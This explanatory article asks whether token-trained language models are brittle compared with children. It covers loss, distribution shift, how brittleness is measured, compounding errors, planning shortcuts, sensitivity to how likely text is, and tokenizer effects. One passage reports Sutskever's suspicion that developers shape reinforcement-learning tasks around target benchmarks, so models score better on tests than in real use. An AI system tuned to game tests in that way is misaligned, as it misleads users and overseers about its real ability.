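# Are token-based language models brittle, and can they generalise to new situations as children do?

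## What do brittleness and fluid abstraction mean?

A large language model is a neural network that, given a stretch of text, assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Researchers disagree about how well the models cope with situations unlike those in their training data. Critics call them brittle, meaning that a small change to a familiar problem, which would hardly trouble a person, can make them get it wrong. Critics usually contrast them with children, who apply what they know in unfamiliar settings and can often learn a new game after watching a few rounds. Fluid abstraction is this ability to infer a rule from a few examples in an unfamiliar setting and use it flexibly.

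### How a language model learns

A token is a piece of text (a word, part of a word or a symbol) that a model reads or writes as one unit. In next-token prediction, the basic form of training, the model sees the beginning of a real text and has to give high probability to the token that actually follows. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, use the opening "So long and thanks for". Their illustrative model, with a vocabulary cut down to four words, gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The penalty for a prediction is the cross-entropy loss, which for a single position comes down to

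loss = −log p(true next token).

If the next word is "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If it is "that", the loss is about 2.53. A model that gave the right word a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. The training program averages the loss over many positions and adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to lower the average.

A model that predicts text can also write it. The software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model can answer questions the same way. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a good predictor gives high probability to "Charles", and then to "Darwin".

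This stage produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably do as a user asks. In a 2025 draft of their chapter on later training, Jurafsky and Martin warn against expecting too much from a model trained only to predict the next word. Developers therefore add instruction tuning, which uses the same next-word prediction loss on instructions paired with good responses. They then use preference training, in which people mark which of two responses is better and the training pushes the model towards the kind they chose.

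Reasoning models are language models that get a further round of training, largely by reinforcement learning, to write out intermediate steps before they answer. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for the outcome of what it wrote, whether or not the wording matches any existing text. The reward can come from a program that checks the answer. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that when every exercise has an unambiguous automatic check, developers don't need a second model to score the answers, and so avoid that model's errors. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), DeepSeek-R1, the model that made this kind of training famous, went through four stages: imitation of worked reasoning, reinforcement learning, imitation of its own best outputs, and reinforcement learning again. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the same company trained separate expert models in fields such as mathematics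 and coding, then trained a single model to match them. By September 2026, the company's report on a successor, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), described fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning as the standard paradigm. That model also learned from images as well as text from the start of its basic training, on 45 trillion tokens in all.

So current systems do not learn by next-token prediction alone, though they still produce their answers as sequences of tokens. People disagree about how much of their ability comes from each stage. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, gives the average loss of several models on the company's own code: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce major new results in mathematics. If those are natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gave to the true next token rose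 from about 37% to 47%. OpenAI treats the loss as the main gauge of a model's latent abilities, which later training draws out. But the company notes that written-out reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering the loss. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have about the same loss, despite being almost three years apart. That would mean nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from the later stages.

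### New surface, new combination, new rule

Distribution shift is a difference between the kinds of cases a model was trained on and those it is tested on. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, a review of more than 400 papers, put it formally. Let x be an input and y the correct output. A shift exists when the joint probability p(x, y) differs between training and test. Since

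p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x),

there are two places where the change can sit. Testing a model on text messages after training it on newspapers changes p(x), the mix of inputs. Announcing that the plus sign now means "multiply" changes p(y | x), the answer that goes with a given input.

To compare models with children, it helps to sort cases by what is new in them. Suppose a model has learned to add prices in dollars. A problem with a new surface keeps the same sum but replaces the dollars with seashells and changes the shoppers' names. A problem with a new combination uses operations that the model has learned separately but never had to combine, such as addition and a percentage discount. Hupkes and colleagues call success on this second kind of problem compositional generalisation.

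A new rule is one the solver has to work out. Suppose 2 ☆ 3 = 7, 4 ☆ 1 = 5 and 5 ☆ 2 = 11. What is 3 ☆ 4? The answer is 13, because the star means "multiply, then add one". The puzzle tests fluid abstraction because nobody has told the solver which operations to use, even though one could describe it as an unusual combination of two familiar ones, multiplication and addition.

Language models can attempt such puzzles through in-context learning, which means picking up a pattern from examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. A model may improve after a few examples without having inferred the rule. Jurafsky and Martin note that even examples with wrong answers can improve performance, apparently because they show what sort of task it is and what an answer should look like. A fair test therefore needs questions that a solver is unlikely to get right without the rule.

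Psychologists also distinguish between near and far transfer of a rule the learner already knows. A learner who understands compound interest on a savings account and applies it to a loan is using near transfer, because the settings are similar. Applying it to the growth of a bacterial colony is far transfer, because only the underlying structure is the same.

With a large language model, it is also hard to know whether a case is new. Hupkes and colleagues observe that developers often keep the training data private, so outsiders cannot tell whether a supposedly invented word or problem already appeared in it.

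### Measuring brittleness

*Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021), a survey, describes a line of work that defines robustness by a model's performance under distribution shift. Brittleness is a failure of robustness with two conditions attached. It is a large loss of accuracy after a change that leaves the structure of the problem the same and that costs people little. That makes it a gap one can measure:

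gap = accuracy on familiar items − accuracy on altered items.

The gap for the model then has to be set against the gap for people on the same items. With invented numbers:

| Test-taker | Familiar items | Altered items | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 84% | 4 points |
| Model A | 94% | 70% | 24 points |
| Model B | 45% | 42% | 3 points |

Model A is brittle. It loses 20 points more than the adults, even though it beats them on the familiar items. Model B is simply weak, but anyone who looked only at the altered items would mistake it for the brittle one. If the adults had dropped from 88% to 66%, we would conclude that the alteration made the problems harder for everyone, and Model A's 24-point drop would be little evidence of brittleness.

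Small tests make the gap uncertain. With 100 separate items in each set, the margin of error on Model A's gap is about 10 points either way, so a five-point gap on a test that size is weak evidence. Measuring the gap in points can also mislead when scores are low. A model that falls from 12% to 4% loses only eight points, but that is two thirds of its original score.

A model can also score low because it has trouble with a test's format. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave models puzzles in which a solver sees a few coloured grids change and must apply the same change to a new one. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, solved 77.1% when the grids came as numbers and 5.6% when they came as pictures, at medium effort and without software tools. People, who saw pictures, solved 73%. The researchers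 also asked for the rule in words, and in the picture condition a substantial share of the models' rules captured the intended idea, even though the models often failed at the later step of producing the right grid. They had trouble even working out the grid's size.

Beger and colleagues use this to illustrate a distinction from cognitive science between performance, which is what a subject scores on a test, and competence, which is the general ability the test is meant to measure. A score can overstate or understate competence. On the numerical grids, the study found that the models reached some right answers by using unintended patterns, so those scores overstated their competence.

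Contamination, meaning that test items or close copies of them were in the training data, can also inflate a model's score. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay on the uneven abilities of language models, gives the example of GPT-4 (2023), which did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones. Contamination also distorts the gap between scores on familiar and altered items. If only the familiar items leaked, the model's score on them is partly recall, and the gap shows how much the model relied on memory. If the altered items leaked as well, the gap can disappear even though the model is still brittle.

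### Skill, and the ability to acquire it

Psychologists draw a related distinction in people, going back to Raymond Cattell, between crystallised and fluid intelligence. Crystallised intelligence is accumulated knowledge and practised skill, of the kind a vocabulary test measures. Fluid intelligence is the ability to reason through problems without a ready-made method. Language models have absorbed far more text than anyone could read, so a high score on a human exam may reflect a great deal of crystallised intelligence. According to the Yale Review essay, people who design exams for humans assume that the candidates have not memorised large portions of the internet.

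In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet built a definition of intelligence around this problem. On this definition, which ARC Prize has adopted for its own tests, a system is intelligent to the degree that it picks up new skills efficiently across a range of tasks. Efficiency here is relative to three quantities: the system's priors (what it has built in before it starts), its experience (the practice or data it gets), and the generalisation difficulty (how far the test goes beyond that practice). Leaving out the weights and averages in Chollet's formula, the contribution of each task that a system masters is roughly

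generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience).

If two players with the same background reach the same standard at an unfamiliar card game, one after 20 hands and the other after 20,000, they are equally skilled, but by Chollet's definition the quick learner is far more intelligent. ARC Prize argues that a developer with unlimited training data can train an AI system to a high level of skill, which hides how well the system generalises. Chollet designed the puzzles in ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, so that such training would help little. Letter-string puzzles, an older test of the same general ability, ask a solver to change one string of letters the way another was changed.

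*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, questions whether so broad a notion as intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, but grants that such efficiency is one manifestation of it. That narrower claim is enough for the comparison with children, though efficiency still has to be distinguished from brittleness. A model that saw enough variations in training to handle any ordinary alteration would be robust, but if it needed thousands of times more practice than a child to get there, it would not be very intelligent by Chollet's measure.

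### Are models brittle, or must they be?

Arguments about brittleness often run together two questions: whether today's models are brittle, and whether training on tokens must make them so.

In late 2025, Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, said of existing systems that "these models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people", as quoted in the Yale Review essay. This is an empirical claim, which tests on particular models can support or undermine. The verdict may change with the next release, so a bad result for GPT-4 in 2023 is evidence about GPT-4 but not necessarily about later models.

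The neural network researcher Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning went much further in 2022. They wrote, "A system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence". This claim covers systems that nobody has built yet, so no list of failures could establish it. An inherent claim like this needs an argument that the training method itself leads to the failure. One can accept the empirical claim without the inherent one. Sutskever himself had argued in 2023 that a network learning to predict text accurately is also learning a model of the world.

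A single system that was trained on language alone and generalised as people do would refute LeCun and Browning's claim that brittleness is inherent in learning from language alone, but the leading models are poor test cases. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also learned from images, and reinforcement learning rewarded it for outcomes, so a defender of the claim can credit any success to those additions. That is a fair reply, but it means the claim no longer applies to many of the systems people use. One counterexample would not refute the weaker claim that learning from tokens makes brittleness likely and hard to remove.

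## Why might next-token prediction make a model brittle?

The simplest argument that brittleness is inherent starts from the fact that a language model writes one token at a time. LeCun argues that mistakes must therefore pile up:

1. Each token carries a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers.
2. That probability is the same for every token, and independent of what happened at the others.
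3. An answer that has left the set of correct answers never gets back into it.
4. So an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which falls exponentially as n grows.

Suppose a model gets one token in a thousand wrong. A 1,000-token answer then has about a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of containing no errors, and a 5,000-token answer has a 0.7% chance. Better training lowers the error rate, but on this argument it only lets answers run longer before errors become likely. With a tenth of the original error rate, the chance of an error-free answer still falls to 37% by 10,000 tokens. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* describes slides from September 2025 in which LeCun calls the problem unfixable "without a major redesign". He favours a system that predicts an abstract summary of what comes next, leaving out most of the detail.

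The formula applies to long answers, whether or not the problem is unfamiliar. It could still help explain brittleness, because a small increase in e, the chance of an error at each token, can greatly reduce accuracy over a long answer. If an unfamiliar setting raises e from 0.0001 to 0.001, few readers would notice the change in any one sentence, but the chance that a 1,000-token answer is correct drops from 90% to 37%.

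### Do errors really compound?

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions its assumptions. LeCun states one of them on his slide, "assuming independence of errors", and Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, notes that LeCun called this a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

In practice, errors are not independent. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that earlier errors in a model's output make further errors more likely. At the same average error rate, errors that cluster can leave more answers free of errors. Suppose the average is 0.001 per token, but the model makes no errors on the easy half of the questions and 0.002 per token on the hard half. Then 57% of 1,000-token answers are correct, compared with 37% if the rate were 0.001 on every question.

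The error rate is probably not constant either. Most tokens in an answer finish a word or a stock phrase, and a model rarely gets them wrong. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) proposes that errors are concentrated in a few key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives. If a 1,000-token answer has 20 of these, each with a 2% chance of error, and the rest are safe, the answer has about a 67% chance of containing no errors. The paper also hypothesises that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the length of the text, because even a book-length argument depends on a limited number of decisions. Accuracy would then fall more slowly than exponentially as answers get longer. This may not hold for a long calculation, where every digit matters.

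The most important assumption is that errors are irrecoverable. In Miranda's alternative, an answer is either on track or off track, and one that goes off track can recover. If an on-track answer has a 0.001 chance of going off track at each token, and an off-track answer has a 0.01 chance of returning, the share of answers on track settles at 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.001), or about 91%, however long the answers get.

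Reasoning models are a good test of LeCun's formula because they write much more than other models. If the formula described them, the extra text should ruin their accuracy. In *SubTokenTest* (2026), a set of tasks that depend on the letters inside words, large reasoning models scored higher than their ordinary counterparts, even though they often used tens or hundreds of times as many tokens. When the researchers cut the reasoning budget of OpenAI's o4-mini (2025), its accuracy fell sharply.

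Researchers have also inserted mistakes into models' working on maths problems and let the models carry on (*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, 2025). Every model showed some ability to recover, including models without reasoning training, which sometimes broke off with remarks like "Wait a minute, let me double-check that". But only DeepSeek-R1 recovered without a meaningful loss of accuracy.

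Reasoning models don't constantly correct themselves, though. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 changed its approach midway in only about 5% of its attempts at one set of maths problems. Those attempts were typically less accurate than the rest. This doesn't show that changing approach does harm, since hard problems may prompt the changes, but it does suggest that such changes explain little of the models' success.

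Whether a model recovers from an error seems to depend heavily on whether something outside the model signals it. *ASIWorld* (2026) put AI agents (models that act through software over many steps) into a survival game. Every agent whose food ran out eventually found something to eat, but the same agents tended to lose track of details in long tasks when no error message reminded them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites 2,518 recorded runs in which one early mistake often made the whole attempt fail, and the agents seldom noticed that they had gone wrong. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, concludes that self-correction without outside feedback is still unreliable. It discusses a hypothesis that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which would make unaided correction harder as models improve.

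The third premise is therefore false in the form LeCun's argument requires, but a weaker version holds. Suppose a model corrects nine errors in ten. Irrecoverable errors occur at a rate of 0.0001 per token, and 90% of 1,000-token answers come out right. At 10,000 tokens, the figure is back to 37%. How soon compounding becomes a problem depends on how well the model and its tools detect mistakes. Miranda's example of such a tool is the Lean proof checker, which rejects invalid steps so that the model can try others. Splitting up the work can also help. *LEAD* (2026) found that models lose accuracy over long runs of steps, even when each step is simple, and need the task broken into parts to stay stable.

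### Learning to follow a path without learning to choose one

LeCun's argument is about mistakes a model makes while writing. In *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) found a problem that arises during training.

Their task is a simplified map. Several roads leave a central town, and each runs through its own chain of villages. The model gets a jumbled list of all the road segments, a starting point (the town) and a destination, and has to write out the route. The only decision is which road to take out of town. Working backwards from the destination makes that easy, since each village has only one neighbour in the direction of the town.

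In standard training, the model predicts each token of the route while seeing the correct earlier tokens, a method called teacher forcing. Given the correct first village, the model can find the second without planning, by looking for the segment that starts at the first, and so on to the end. *The Factorization Curse* (2024) calls this shortcut the "Clever Hans" cheat, after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from the people around it. The shortcut gives a low loss on nearly every token, so very little of the training then pushes the model towards the backward search needed to find the first village. During a test, the model must choose the first village itself, and if it can only guess among five roads, it will be right one time in five.

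The model fails on new maps of exactly the kind it trained on, so it lacks the skill itself. This differs from brittleness, which concerns how a model performs when something changes.

The same kind of network can learn the task when it is trained differently, so the network doesn't explain the failure either. Bachmann and Nagarajan found that it learned when trained to write the route in reverse. It could also learn when it had to predict the whole route from the map alone, without seeing any correct earlier steps. *The Factorization Curse* reports success with a third method, in which the model learns to fill in missing tokens from whatever surrounds them.

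These remedies all change what the model has to predict, so they don't rule out next-token prediction as the cause. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) kept standard teacher forcing and changed only the data, inserting a later stretch of the route as a hint before the route itself. Models trained this way solved longer planning problems than models with ordinary next-token training could, which weakens the case for blaming next-token prediction itself.

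Bachmann and Nagarajan's experiment shows that a model can reach a low loss by a shortcut without learning the decision that matters, but it doesn't show that next-token predictors cannot plan. Whether the shortcut appears depends on the order of the text, and people often write down conclusions without the search that led to them. Reasoning models can in principle avoid the shortcut by writing out a search backward from the goal before they give the answer.

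### Likely answers and unlikely ones

Training on text may also bias a model towards likely text, even in tasks where likelihood should not matter. The main evidence comes from *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, PNAS, 2024), first released as *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). "Autoregression" here means predicting each word from the words before it.

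The argument has two premises. One is that a model trained to predict text looks for the most probable output given the input. By Bayes' rule, that is the output which maximises

P(input | output) · P(output).

In a task with only one right answer, such as decoding a cipher, the left-hand factor should be enough to determine the answer, because it is zero for every wrong one. The argument also assumes that a model never estimates this factor perfectly. Wrong answers therefore keep some probability, and the right-hand factor, which measures how common the output is as a piece of text, influences the result. The model should therefore make more errors when the right answer is an unlikely piece of text. It should also make more errors when the task is rare in the training data, because its estimates are rougher.

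McCoy and colleagues used a coded message that reads "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", and GPT-4 wrote "own" instead of "owl". To illustrate with invented numbers, if a model favours "owl" by 19 to 1 based on the code alone, but "own" is 1,000 times as likely as "owl" at that point in an English sentence, the combined odds are about 53 to 1 in favour of "own".

Their central experiment used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?" All 25 shifts use the same procedure, but some are more common online than others. People use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers in forums, Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and a shift of 1 is the obvious textbook example. The researchers told each model which shift to undo, showed it an example and gave it 100 ordinary sentences from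 a news site to decode.

The June 2023 version of GPT-4 decoded 82% of the messages with a shift of 1 and 76% of those with a shift of 3, but only 2% of those with a shift of 2. It scored at least 50% on the three common shifts and below 3% on all the others. It turned one message with a shift of 10, about a professor who founded a newspaper, into the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech.

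To test whether the likelihood of the answer mattered, the researchers kept the shift at 13 and varied the sentences. GPT-4 got 51% right when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% when they replaced some of the words with unlikely ones and shuffled the order.

The other tasks mostly showed the same pattern:

| Task for GPT-4 (2023) | Common or likely case | Rare or unlikely case |
|---|---|---|
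| Join the first letters of words / the second letters | 76% | 3% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 / by 7/5 and add 31 | 33% | 0% |
| Sort words alphabetically / in reverse | 80% | 32% |
| Reverse a list of words: likely answer / unlikely answer | 97% | 53% |
| Sort numbers upwards / downwards | 82% | 80% |

The last row helps check whether GPT-4 simply has trouble doing things backwards. If it did, it should have struggled with descending numerical order as well as reverse alphabetical order, but it did equally well on ascending and descending order. Web pages mention those two orders about equally often, while they mention alphabetical order about 150 times as often as its reverse.

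How common the input was mattered less, with little or no effect on most tasks in the PNAS study. The exception was recalling public figures' birthdays, which a model can't work out from the name. The pattern also doesn't fit every detail, since GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with 13, which is by far the most common shift online. McCoy and colleagues claim only that unlikely cases are harder for models, not impossible. People who decode a message by hand also guess words from context, so some of them would write "own" for "owl" too. But a person who had mastered shifts of 1 and 3 would be unlikely to fail at 2.

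Extra training can remove much of this brittleness. In a follow-up study, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested the September 2024 preview of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It did almost as well on rare tasks as on common ones. On the letter-joining task, it scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters. Scores that close to 100% can hide a difference, so the researchers made some tasks harder. When every word in a list began with the letter i, o1 was again substantially better at sorting the words into alphabetical order than into reverse order. It also tended to write more hidden reasoning for unlikely answers, and for the rare versions of some tasks, even where its accuracy was no lower.

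The effect of unlikely answers was more persistent. On the cipher, o1's accuracy fell from 92% for the most likely sentences to 47% for the least likely. That 45-point drop is no smaller than GPT-4's 38-point drop, although o1 kept about half of its accuracy on the least likely sentences, while GPT-4 kept only about a quarter.

Evidence on newer models is piecemeal. In the cipher task of *SubTokenTest*, GPT-5 (2025) decoded 40% of messages exactly, against 25% for GPT-4, but these overall scores don't show whether unlikely messages were harder. *Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?* (Sweigart, April 2026) reported that even fast chat models could read a message with a shift of 13. This was an easy case, because 13 was the most common shift and the message was ordinary English.

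*FreqBLiMP* (2026) gives better evidence that rarity still matters. It tested models' grammar on sentences with common words and on matching sentences with rare ones. When asked directly about one kind of passive sentence, six base models averaged 91% accuracy with common words and 76% with rare ones. But the drop depended on the construction and the test method. For verbs that describe causing something, accuracy fell by nine percentage points when researchers asked the models directly, but didn't fall when they compared the probabilities the models gave to correct and incorrect sentences. At least some of the apparent weakness therefore came from difficulty answering the question rather than from the models' underlying grammar.

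### A curve through the past

Chollet's objection is broader. He and Matthew Watson set it out in the third edition of their textbook, Manning's *Deep Learning with Python* (2025). Mynavi News quotes the Japanese edition, from March 2026, in which they compare a deep learning model to a database that interpolates between an enormous number of patterns. To interpolate is to estimate a value that lies between known ones. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

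1. Training fits a curve to past examples.
2. Once training ends, the curve no longer changes.
3. Such a curve is reliable close to the examples and unreliable far from them.
4. So a model can deal with what resembles its training data, but it cannot adapt to anything really new.

A flexible curve fitted to the squares of the numbers from 0 to 10 will probably give a good estimate for the square of 5.5. But it could be wildly wrong at 20, because nothing in the fitting controlled its shape there.

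Chollet and Watson conclude that whether a language model can solve a problem depends entirely on how familiar the problem is, not on how complex it is. They recall that for some months after its release, ChatGPT answered that 10 kilograms of steel and one kilogram of feathers weigh the same. That is the correct answer to the trick question found all over the web, in which both weights are one kilogram.

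Chollet kept the argument in the third edition, which came out after the first reasoning models, but he and Watson direct it mainly at the idea that larger models and more data will be enough. They argue that scaling up improves scores on tests that are close to memory tests but leaves the basic limitation in place. They propose combining deep learning, which they consider good at intuition and pattern recognition, with methods that work more like computer programs and can handle step-by-step reasoning and planning. A reasoning model that writes out and checks its steps arguably goes some way toward this, although a neural network still produces every step.

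The second premise is true of the weights, but the prompt changes every time, and in-context learning lets a model use the same weights to carry out different procedures depending on the examples in the prompt. The third premise doesn't specify what counts as close. If a network has learned a general procedure in training, a case that looks remote can be easy. McCoy and colleagues found a hint of this in Claude 3 (2024), which decoded some rare cipher shifts well where GPT-4 failed. They took this as a sign of a more general method, although Claude 3 still did best at the familiar shift of 13.

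### Does good prediction require a model of the world?

Sutskever gave a more ambitious reply in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that "predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality" that produced it. On this view, statistics about text are a compressed record of the people and things the text describes. To predict what someone will write next, it helps to have a model of what that person believes and wants.

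For example, there are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, and a network could in theory store the product of each. A network that had learned to multiply would need far less machinery to predict them all, including those missing from its training data. Training a network to predict can therefore push it to learn the rule. Similarly, the physicist Adam Brown of Google DeepMind argued in a debate with LeCun, which The Decoder covered in late 2025, that models solve Mathematical Olympiad problems that were not in their training data, and that analysis of their internal circuits suggests they develop pathways for mathematics that nobody programmed.

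The weak point in Sutskever's argument is the word "well", because a model can predict well without predicting perfectly. Perfect prediction might require a full model of the world, but training only reduces the average loss, which rare situations barely affect. Suppose one token in a million depends on an unusual rule, and a model gives the right token a probability of 1% there instead of 99%. Its average loss rises by less than 0.000005. A model can therefore predict extremely well on average and still handle rare cases poorly, much as GPT-4 did with a shift of 2.

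Sutskever spoke to Patel again in November 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever*), and by then he was stressing that models generalise much worse than people. He described asking a model to fix a bug and having it introduce a second one. When the user points out the second bug, the model apologises and brings back the first. He compared today's models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while another student practises for 100 hours and also does well. He and Patel both thought the second student would have the better career.

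Part of his explanation is reinforcement learning, not next-token prediction. Companies choose the training tasks for this stage, and he suspects that they take inspiration from the tests they want a new model to do well on. The models then do better on those tests than in real use. He thinks evolution might explain the human advantage in sight and movement, but people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, and those are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. He concludes that people may have a better learning method.

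Sutskever's two positions are compatible. In 2023 he was talking about what accurate prediction requires, and in 2025 about how well the resulting skills transfer to new situations and how much data they take to learn. Even in 2023 he said that if language models disappointed, the most likely reason would be poor reliability. But the later remark somewhat weakens the earlier one, because if today's models do contain a model of the world, it has not been enough to make them generalise as people do.

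### What "inherent" would have to mean

A training method can make some errors unavoidable without making models inherently brittle. Anyone who argues that brittleness is inherent has to show that models will keep losing far more accuracy than people when problems are altered, however developers train them.

For compounding error, that would require a minimum rate of irrecoverable mistakes that no training, checking or outside tool could reduce, and the rate would have to be high enough to matter at lengths people can manage. LeCun's formula takes the error rate e as given, so it can't show that such a minimum exists. People also leave some mistakes uncorrected, and they complete long pieces of work by revising. The argument has one advantage over LeCun and Browning's claim about language alone, which is that it still applies to models trained on images or with reinforcement learning, because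 they still write one token at a time.

The planning failure occurs only when a particular training method is paired with particular data. Next-token prediction can learn the task if the data present the solution in a different order.

The argument from probability is the closest to a general law, but it isn't specific to tokens. McCoy and colleagues expect any system that models text to be sensitive to how likely a piece of text is, and any system that learns from statistics to do better on common tasks. This gives reason to expect a bias that never quite disappears. For a large gap between common and rare tasks to be permanent, models' estimates would also have to stay poor on rare tasks, and o1's results on those tasks suggest that they won't. McCoy and colleagues suggest that adding components that don't use probabilities, such as a module that runs program code, might remove the problem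 in some cases.

To test Chollet's argument, researchers would need to fix a measure of how far a problem lies from the training data before seeing the model's answer. Otherwise a defender could attribute any success to interpolation and any failure to novelty, and no result could count against the argument. With such a measure, they could test whether accuracy falls as distance grows, as the argument implies, for simple problems as well as hard ones and no matter how the model was trained.

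## How much trouble comes from splitting text into tokens?

Some failures that look like poor abstraction may come from the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens before the network processes it. Splitting can hide details needed to answer a question. For example, a model that miscounts the letters in a word may be unable to count, or it may not receive the letters as separate inputs.

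### How a tokenizer builds its pieces

Most current models use byte-pair encoding, which *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes in two stages. The first stage builds a vocabulary. The program splits a collection of text into bytes, units of storage that each hold one English letter, then repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token. Suppose the collection is just "merry" four times, "ferry" three times, "her" three times and "dry" twice.

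1. The most frequent pair is e + r, with 10 occurrences, so "er" becomes a token.
2. The most frequent pair is now r + y, with 9, so "ry" becomes a token.
3. Next comes er + ry, with 7, so "erry" becomes a token.

In the second stage, the tokenizer applies the same merges, in the same order, to new text. For example, "berry" starts as b, e, r, r, y and ends up as two tokens, "b" and "erry".

The network receives each token as an ID number. If the single bytes are numbered 0 to 255 and new tokens follow in order, "berry" becomes 98 and 258. The number 258 doesn't show that the token contains two r's, so the model has to learn that from its training data, for example from text where someone spells out a word.

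### Counting the letters in "strawberry"

The best-known failure is miscounting the r's in "strawberry". *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) traces this to the tokenizer of GPT-4o (2024), which splits the word into three tokens, the last of them "berry". To answer correctly, the model must have learned that "berry" contains two r's and the other two tokens contain one.

Splitting doesn't make exact counting impossible, though. As *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out, the count for a word is the sum of the counts for its tokens:

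r's in the word = r's in token 1 + r's in token 2 + …

Since the vocabulary is finite, a model could in principle store the letter counts for every token and add up the counts for the tokens in a word. For "berry" in the example above, the sum is 0 + 2.

Splitting text into tokens seems to interfere more with locating a letter in a word than with counting how often it appears. *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) tested whether accuracy depends on how the tokenizer splits a word, using seven models, none of them reasoning models. GPT-4o counted a given letter correctly 89% of the time. Across the models, the number of tokens in a word had almost no correlation with counting accuracy (−0.05 on average). The length of the word (−0.21) and the true count (−0.31) correlated more strongly. GPT-4o gave the position of a letter's first occurrence correctly only 65% of the time, and its accuracy fell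 as the token containing the letter got longer. That correlation was modest, at about −0.25, but stronger than for any other property the researchers measured.

Models also miscount things that tokenization doesn't hide. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) reports that models counted the items in a list 7 to 24 percentage points more accurately when the items were random strings, although those lists took about four times as many tokens. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found that small open models were close to chance at counting letters. The Gemma and Qwen models gave nearly the same answer every time, typically 1, which suggests that they weren't counting. Landymore (2026), in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted*, described a viral video in which ChatGPT's voice mode spelled out "seventeen" letter by letter and still said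 that it had three e's. Landymore cites an OpenAI employee who said the voice mode was running an older model, not GPT-6.

Spelling provides better evidence against the tokenizer. In *Byte Language Models* (2026), token-based models spelled between 52% and 82% of ordinary words correctly, but at least 99% of random strings. Random strings contain few common letter sequences, so the tokenizer splits them into small pieces and the model receives nearly every letter separately. Similarly, Edman and Fraser (2026) note in *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling* that token-based models can score close to 100% on letter tasks in Amharic, despite very little training on the language. This is probably because their vocabularies have hardly any merged tokens for its script.

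Reasoning models get round the problem by spelling words out as they reason, as *SubTokenTest* observed in DeepSeek-R1. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b scored 97.2% on counting characters and 99.4% on recognising palindromes. But it scored only 6.8% on index-to-span, a task that depends on exact positions in a string.

Quick answers about spelling remain unreliable. In April 2026, ChatGPT's official account announced that the chatbot could "at long last" count the r's in "strawberry". When a TechRadar reporter tried GPT-5.5, it got "strawberry" right but found only two of the three r's in "cranberry" (*ChatGPT anunció que por fin puede superar la sencilla prueba*, 2026). TechRadar suspected that OpenAI had fixed specific cases. A month later, Google's AI search summaries were finding an "f" in "Google" (Divya, *Google's AI may be smart enough to write code,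 but spelling?*, 2026). These anecdotes show that the errors still happen, but not how often.

### Adding numbers from the wrong end

Splitting has a larger effect on arithmetic. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a token for every number of one, two or three digits, and their tokenizer cut longer numbers into threes from the left. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, give this example:

- From the left: 830·208·0 + 352·945·6 = 118·315·36
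- From the right: 8·302·080 + 3·529·456 = 11·831·536

When numbers are split into tokens from the left, the first token of each number being added represents ten-thousands, but the first token of the answer represents hundred-thousands. Splitting from the right lines the tokens up by place value, as in a sum on paper.

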